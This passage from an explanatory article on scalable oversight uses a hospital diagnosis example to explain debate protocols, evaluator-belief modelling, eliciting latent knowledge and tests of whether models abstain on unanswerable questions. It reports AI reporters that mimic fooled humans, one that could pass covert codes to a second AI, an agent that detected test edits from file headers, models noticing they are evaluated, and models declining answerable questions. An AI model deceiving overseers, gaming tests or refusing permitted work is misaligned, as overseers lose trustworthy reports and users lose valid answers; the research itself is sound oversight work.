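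ρ measures stability, and r is set to 1/ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors coincide. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. Three of the researchers found and corrected a faulty definition of stability in an earlier version of the proof.

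The protocol allows for uncertain estimates, so a 60% probability on an unsettled subclaim is not a problem in itself. A problem arises if the person has to rule on "this patient had A" in the last round. Suppose they always rule "yes" on undecidable files. If the estimator gives an honest 60%, the prover can answer "too low" and gain 0.4 every time. The estimator can avoid this loss only by raising its estimate to 100%, so it learns to predict the person's habit. The proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that every question has a proof of "yes" or of "no" that can be checked using correct human judgements.

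The hospital can instead ask the debaters, for example, whether anything in the file favours one infection over the other. That question has an answer, but "nothing does" is hard to defend in this game. Suppose the file has 32 pages and the prover repeatedly halves it, claiming each time that neither half contains a clue. The claim fails if either half contains one, so ρ is 2. Five halvings lead to a single page, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/2⁶, or 1/64. A person who reads one page at random has a 1 in 32 chance of finding a lone decisive passage, so the protocol is no more efficient here than spot checks. A claim that a particular page settles the question is much easier to defend, because a person can read that page.

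### Feedback from someone who saw only part

People who judge debates or rate answers often see only part of what happened. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had succeeded when the hand was only in front of the ball, and their approval taught it the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting an evaluator's approval as a response to what she *believed* had happened. They assume that the real value of a behaviour is the sum of each feature's strength times the value the evaluator places on that feature. They treat her feedback as the same sum, but with the strengths she believes the features have.

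Let g be the value of grasping the ball and f the value of hovering in front of it. From the front, the two look alike, and the evaluator always believes she is seeing a grasp. If she gives every such video 1 point, the feedback shows that g = 1 but doesn't determine f. A reward function with f = −5 fits the feedback as well as one with f = 2, and a robot trained on the second would hover instead of grasping. More videos from the same angle wouldn't rule out either function.

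A different kind of video does. Suppose something partly hides the hand, the evaluator thinks a grasp and a hover equally likely, and she gives 0.5 points. Then

0.5g + 0.5f = 0.5,

so f = 0. She never had to see a hover clearly. Lang and Forré prove the general version, in which the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They call such a belief model complete. If some feature never affects what evaluators believe, its value can stay ambiguous however much feedback they give.

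All this depends on knowing what the evaluator believed. Suppose the hospital has learned from the clear files that a physician values a correct diagnosis at 1 point, and she gives 1 point to "certainly A" on an undecidable file. If she was convinced that the patient had A, her wish for correct diagnoses explains the rating. If she knew that the probability was 60%, that wish explains only 0.6 points, and the other 0.4 must come from a taste for answers that sound certain. The rating alone doesn't show whether she wants the model to sound certain, so the hospital could ask for her probability when she rates the answer.

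Nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré also define a weaker requirement. A belief model "covers" the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and a complete model that covers the true one can replace it. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Even a perfect belief model would reveal only what the physician wants, not which infection the patient had, because the physician doesn't know that.

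### What the model knows and people don't

Sometimes the model has the missing fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. If a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the forecast will still look good. But the predictor could hardly forecast the picture correctly without representing the swap somewhere in its calculations.

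The report's question is how to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they know the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when the supervisor needs the truth. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does.

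Suppose a model has learned to read the nurse's shorthand and no physician can. On a file whose shorthand proves B, the direct translator answers "B", while the human simulator answers "60% A", as a physician would. The model contains the answer, so a supervisor can hope to extract it. If the model forecasts the later course of such illnesses better than anyone unsure of the infection could, its "60% A" is suspect. Christiano and colleagues use a similar test for whether a model has better information than it reports.

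Unless the model saw the diagnosis in training, it can't reveal the diagnosis for any of the 300 undecidable files, because processing a file can't add information about the infection. If physicians know the base rate, both reporters output "60% A", so these files can't show which one the hospital has trained.

Attempts to favour the direct translator can even do damage on such questions. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited solutions to the problem and received 197 proposals. Its summary, *ELK prize results*, describes one that starts from two situations with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart because the predictor's internal state contains more than the video. The proposal was therefore to reward reporters whose answers vary more.

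The objection is that a reporter can use irrelevant details of the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit what people can see. On the undecidable files, such a reporter might answer "certainly A" 60% of the time and "certainly B" 40% of the time. Its answers would look like discoveries, but they would be right less often than always answering "A".

Another proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could use its answers as a code when people can't answer the question themselves. For example, if asked for a diagnosis, it could say "A" or "B" to pass on an unrelated fact useful to the second AI, and nobody could tell if the diagnosis was false.

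As a more modest precaution against mistaken labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. A physician who follows this rule won't penalise an honest "60% A", and will penalise "certainly A" only if she recognises that the file doesn't justify the certainty.

The report also covers only facts that people have the concepts to understand. If an event has a cause entirely beyond human understanding, the reporter may call it chance. Likewise, a model might rely on a pattern in the records' wording that no physician has a name for, while its reporter says that nothing in the file favours A or B. Physicians could not refute that by reading the file, but a trial on the other hospital's tested patients might expose the pattern.

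## Testing whether the trained model knows what cannot be known

After training its model, the hospital has to find out whether the model's "60% A" depends on what is in the file. Researchers usually test oversight methods by sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 for tasks where a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' judgement as an upper bound on the quality of supervision available to the model.

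Their first experiment used the answer keys of two existing tests in place of experts. One test had exam questions, and the other had questions about long stories that people had five minutes to read. People who could chat with a model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still measures an oversight method by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

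Experts can't fill that role for the 300 undecided files. Suppose one oversight method produces a model that answers "certainly A" and another produces one that answers "60% A". Physicians whose best guess is "A" would mark all the first model's answers correct, although about 120 are wrong, and the hospital would choose the worse method.

The physicians could instead grade only whether the file settles the diagnosis. But they may miss a clue, or confuse what they already know with what the file shows. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) faced the second problem in *Load-Bearing Context* with puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which people work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. A specialist who already knows the language can't easily separate what the examples reveal from what she remembers.

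Difficult benchmarks don't test whether a model can identify questions whose answers cannot be known, either. Each of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam has a known solution. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports a calibration error on these questions of 50% for GPT-5 and 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could reduce that error to zero and still have a model that treats every question as answerable.

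A tester can get around all this by starting with questions whose answers somebody knows and making them unanswerable for the model.

### Deleting the evidence

The tester takes a file that clearly shows an infection, makes a second version without the passage that settles the diagnosis, and gives the model each version in a separate session. If the model is equally sure of the infection both times, its answer doesn't depend on that passage.

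A model's answer may depend on something the tester overlooked. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, from a dataset, then asked an AI agent which gene identifies that type. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but answered "PECAM1" anyway because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark marked this as correct. An agent can reach such an answer from memory or by ruling out the other options, so Zhang and Li also made versions in which the data pointed to a different answer, and versions with meaningless codes in place of gene names.

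Deleting evidence from a file can also leave enough behind to answer the question. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) had two people check 250 claims, each paired with evidence that was supposed to be related but inconclusive. The checkers rejected 10.8% of the pairs, in some cases because the evidence settled the claim. If a tenth of the hospital's stripped files still contained a decisive clue, a perfect model would decline only 90% of them and so appear to make mistakes.

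The same researchers showed how a model can pass by recognising the style of the edit. They trained a small model to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. When every training example of the last kind had a placeholder instead of evidence, the model learned to label placeholders perfectly, but it recognised none of 54 checked examples where the evidence was related to the claim and insufficient. Training on unrelated evidence raised the share it recognised to 22%, and training on evidence that nearly settled the claim raised it to 69%.

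A file's format can reveal an edit. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a change from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file, so Zhang and Li passed every file, including the originals, through the same program. The hospital should do this too, and should add a third copy from which it has deleted only an irrelevant passage. A model that also declines to answer from this copy is reacting to the editing. The hospital could also ask physicians to tell the stripped files from naturally undecided ones. If they can do it easily, a good score on the stripped files is weak evidence of how the model handles the undecided ones.

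The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to remark that it is being evaluated. Mixing test files into ordinary work makes them harder to spot.

### Drawing the answer by chance

A tester can also write a program that generates files by picking infection A with 60% probability and infection B otherwise, then adding symptoms that are equally common in both. For every file, the model should report exactly a 60% probability of A, and nobody has to judge whether a clue remains.

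The program can add partial clues too. Suppose it gives a rash to 80% of A patients and 30% of B patients. Then

P(A | rash) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%,

P(A | no rash) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 30%.

The tester can compare the model's report on each file with the correct probability, which is impossible with real patients. Majmudar and Filatova describe a dataset called TreeCut that gives similar certainty for arithmetic. Each problem is built from a tree of linked quantities, and removing one link on the path to the answer makes the problem provably unsolvable.

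Generated files are tidier than real ones, however. A model may do well on them because the odds are easy to extract, or because it has learned patterns in how the program writes them, and then do badly on pages of nurses' notes. Failure is more informative than success, because a model that can't report 60% when the file contains nothing else relevant is unlikely to report the right odds in harder conditions.

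### Holding back the outcome

The other hospital could supply real files and withhold the tissue results until the model has answered. The model's probabilities could then be checked directly against those results. These files also have natural gaps, so they are the closest match to the 300 undecided ones.

But a model can sometimes predict a result that has been hidden from it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) uses questions whose answers come from web pages published after a cut-off date, and treats them as unanswerable for a model without access to those pages. GPT-OSS 120B has a published knowledge cut-off earlier than all of the pages, yet it scored 19.8% on these questions without search. It must have guessed some of the answers or inferred them from older information. A model that declined every question would have looked perfect while withholding answers it could have worked out.

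Newer models may have seen the pages in training, which makes the test less useful with every release. A result also has to exist before anyone can seal it, and there is no known answer to whether *Sinosauropteryx* feathers changed colour with age.

### Scoring 200 files

Suppose the hospital takes 100 clear files from patients with known infections, 60 with A and 40 with B, and makes a stripped copy of each, for a total of 200 test files. In the instructions, the hospital tells the model that 60% of these patients had A and explains how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. The model may either name an infection or abstain and give a probability.

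On the intact copies, the model names the right infection 87 times and the wrong one 3 times, and declines 10 times. On the stripped copies, it declines 80 times and answers "A" the other 20 times. Of those 20 patients, 12 had A and 8 had B.

| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped files declined | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| Intact files wrongly declined | 10 of 100 | 10% | 6–17% |
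| Errors among files answered outright | 11 of 110 | 10% | 6–17% |
| Pairs handled correctly | 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| Patients with A among declined stripped files | 48 of 80 | 60% | 49–70% |

The standard error of a share p among n files is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4 percentage points for the first row. Halving it would take four times as many files. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than adding and subtracting two standard errors when a share is close to zero. Even for the model that recognised none of 54 examples, Qiu, Han and Huang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 6.6%.

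The first two measures should be read together. A model that declines everything gets 100% on both, and its error rate is undefined because it has answered nothing, as Terven and colleagues point out. The difference between the two measures, here 70 points, shows how much the evidence changes the model's behaviour. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on questions about images, uses a stricter measure called dual accuracy, which gives credit for a pair of questions only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and declines the unsolvable one. The fourth row assumes that the model did both for 70 patients.

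The 10% error rate counts the 12 lucky guesses on stripped files as correct, although nothing in those files justified an outright answer. If all 20 outright answers on stripped files count as errors, the rate rises to 21%, with an interval of 14–29%. The rate also depends on the mix of files. In the archive, with 700 clear files and 300 undecided ones, the same behaviour would produce 690 outright answers and 45 errors, or 6.5%, if lucky guesses again count as correct.

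Suppose the model's average report on the 80 stripped files it declined was 68% A. The outcomes alone can't show that this is miscalibrated, since 68% lies within the interval in the last row. But the tester set the proportion of A at 60%, so if deletion left no clues, the right report for every stripped file is 60%, and the model's average is 8 points too high. If its reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, the sampling error of that average is only about 1.1 points. The tester should also look at individual reports, because reports of 96% on half the files and 40% on the rest would average 68% too.

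Results that combine both copies of a patient's file are not fully independent, so the usual formulas can misstate the error. The standard remedy is to resample the test's patients at random, with replacement, thousands of times, keeping both copies of each file together. The spread of the results recalculated from these samples gives the interval.

A model could still pass this test by declining whatever it finds difficult. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that detecting a wrong answer and detecting an unanswerable question require different signals. The hospital should therefore add files that are hard to read but settle the diagnosis, such as those with the nurse's shorthand. A model that can't read them can say so, but it shouldn't report that the record is inconclusive.

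### What current models do

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information. For three sets of mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and was right on 88% of a sample labelled by people. If it misjudged abstentions and other responses at the same rate, a true abstention rate of 80% would be measured as 73%.

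The 20 models tested did very well on one set of famous unknowns but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics, where that training had made their answers more accurate. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't state it in their answers.

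All of those models are now old, but more capable models still aren't always better at abstaining. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer models on 194 questions from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, both with four possible answers and the option to abstain. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one.

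| Model | Declined, right answer offered | Declined, right answer removed | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 (5.7 to 16.6) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 (5.7 to 16.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 (0.9 to 11.6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 (0.6 to 7.4) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 (−0.1 to 5.4) |
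| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 (−1.7 to 6.9) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 (0.3 to 3.3) |

Astra declined 63% of the questions that had a right answer. A tester who looked only at the questions without one would miss this and think that Astra was good at recognising such questions. Only the changes for Astra and Fable 5.1 remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models.

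These figures partly measure knowledge of the Arctic, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that the answer is missing. No Arctic expert checked the items. Every question also still had an answer in the research literature, so the test is not a close match for an undecidable file.

Zhang and Li's experiment is closer, because it changed the evidence itself. They gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. When the decisive evidence was gone, they reported in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the data pointed to a different answer, they followed it 61% of the time.

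Only 41% of their runs were right on the original data, reacted when the evidence was missing and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The figure was 35% for Opus 5.5 and 33% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but 56% for Haiku 4.5, which was the least accurate of the five models tested and may have relied less on memory. A test that replaced gene names with codes supports that explanation. On ten of the questions, the change cut the Claude agents' accuracy when they had no data from 87% to 27%, and raised how often they followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%.

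The format was partly responsible, because the agents had to choose one of the offered answers. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit the Claude agents earned for giving the original answer after the evidence was gone. It did not change their accuracy on intact data.

Permission to abstain did not make models abstain reliably in Majmudar and Filatova's puzzles. They made two altered versions of each of 53 puzzles by deleting one translated example, chosen at random in one version and for its importance in the other. They told the models to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. Excluding puzzles on which the same model had also abstained before the deletion, the counts were 0, 2 and 21. Abstaining was not always warranted, because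 some deletions removed nothing essential and a model can sometimes reconstruct a missing word from related ones. But Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after targeted ones, so its abstentions did not depend on how important the deleted example was.

Scores are much higher on some other tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 93.8% on a test of whether models invent missing context, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on questions with false premises. An absent tool or document is probably easier to notice than one missing line in a long file, so a high score on noticing the first is weak evidence that a model will notice the second.

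Training can shift these results considerably. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut a small model's error rate on competition mathematics from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its rate of correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. But those problems all have answers, so the model learned when it was likely to fail, not when a question was unanswerable.

### Signs of bad training

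A model that has learned a stock hedge gives the same explanation whatever the file contains. It may also start hedging because of something in its instructions. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that adding one unanswerable example to the prompts of 13 models led them to decline 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 on average, against 0.75 for the questions they still answered, a difference that could be due to chance. The example made the models more likely to decline in general, but not noticeably better at choosing which questions to decline.

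Another sign is that confidence stays the same when the evidence is removed. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a model that reads a document and picks one of several options. Its average confidence was 57% on documents of only filler text. Two versions trained further averaged 67% and 83%, close to their confidence on documents with evidence. When asked whether a text was positive, negative or neutral, the original model chose the same option for 91% of the filler documents, and one of the retrained versions chose it for all of them.

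Checking only the final answer can miss this fault. In one test in *SELD* (2026), models still gave the same correct answer to 18–22% of questions after researchers removed the evidence needed to answer them. The hospital should therefore compare the probabilities a model gives for the intact and stripped copies, even when it names the same infection both times.

A model may also decline based on the topic instead of the evidence. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a question's subject area alone roughly predicts whether a model knows the answer, so a model can appear to know its limits by reacting to the subject. Suppose the hospital took all its stripped files from the tropical ward and all its intact ones from the children's ward. A model could get a perfect score on declining by turning down every tropical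 file, without looking for evidence. If each patient's file appears in both versions, that model declines both copies or neither, so the difference between its rates of declining stripped and intact files falls to zero.
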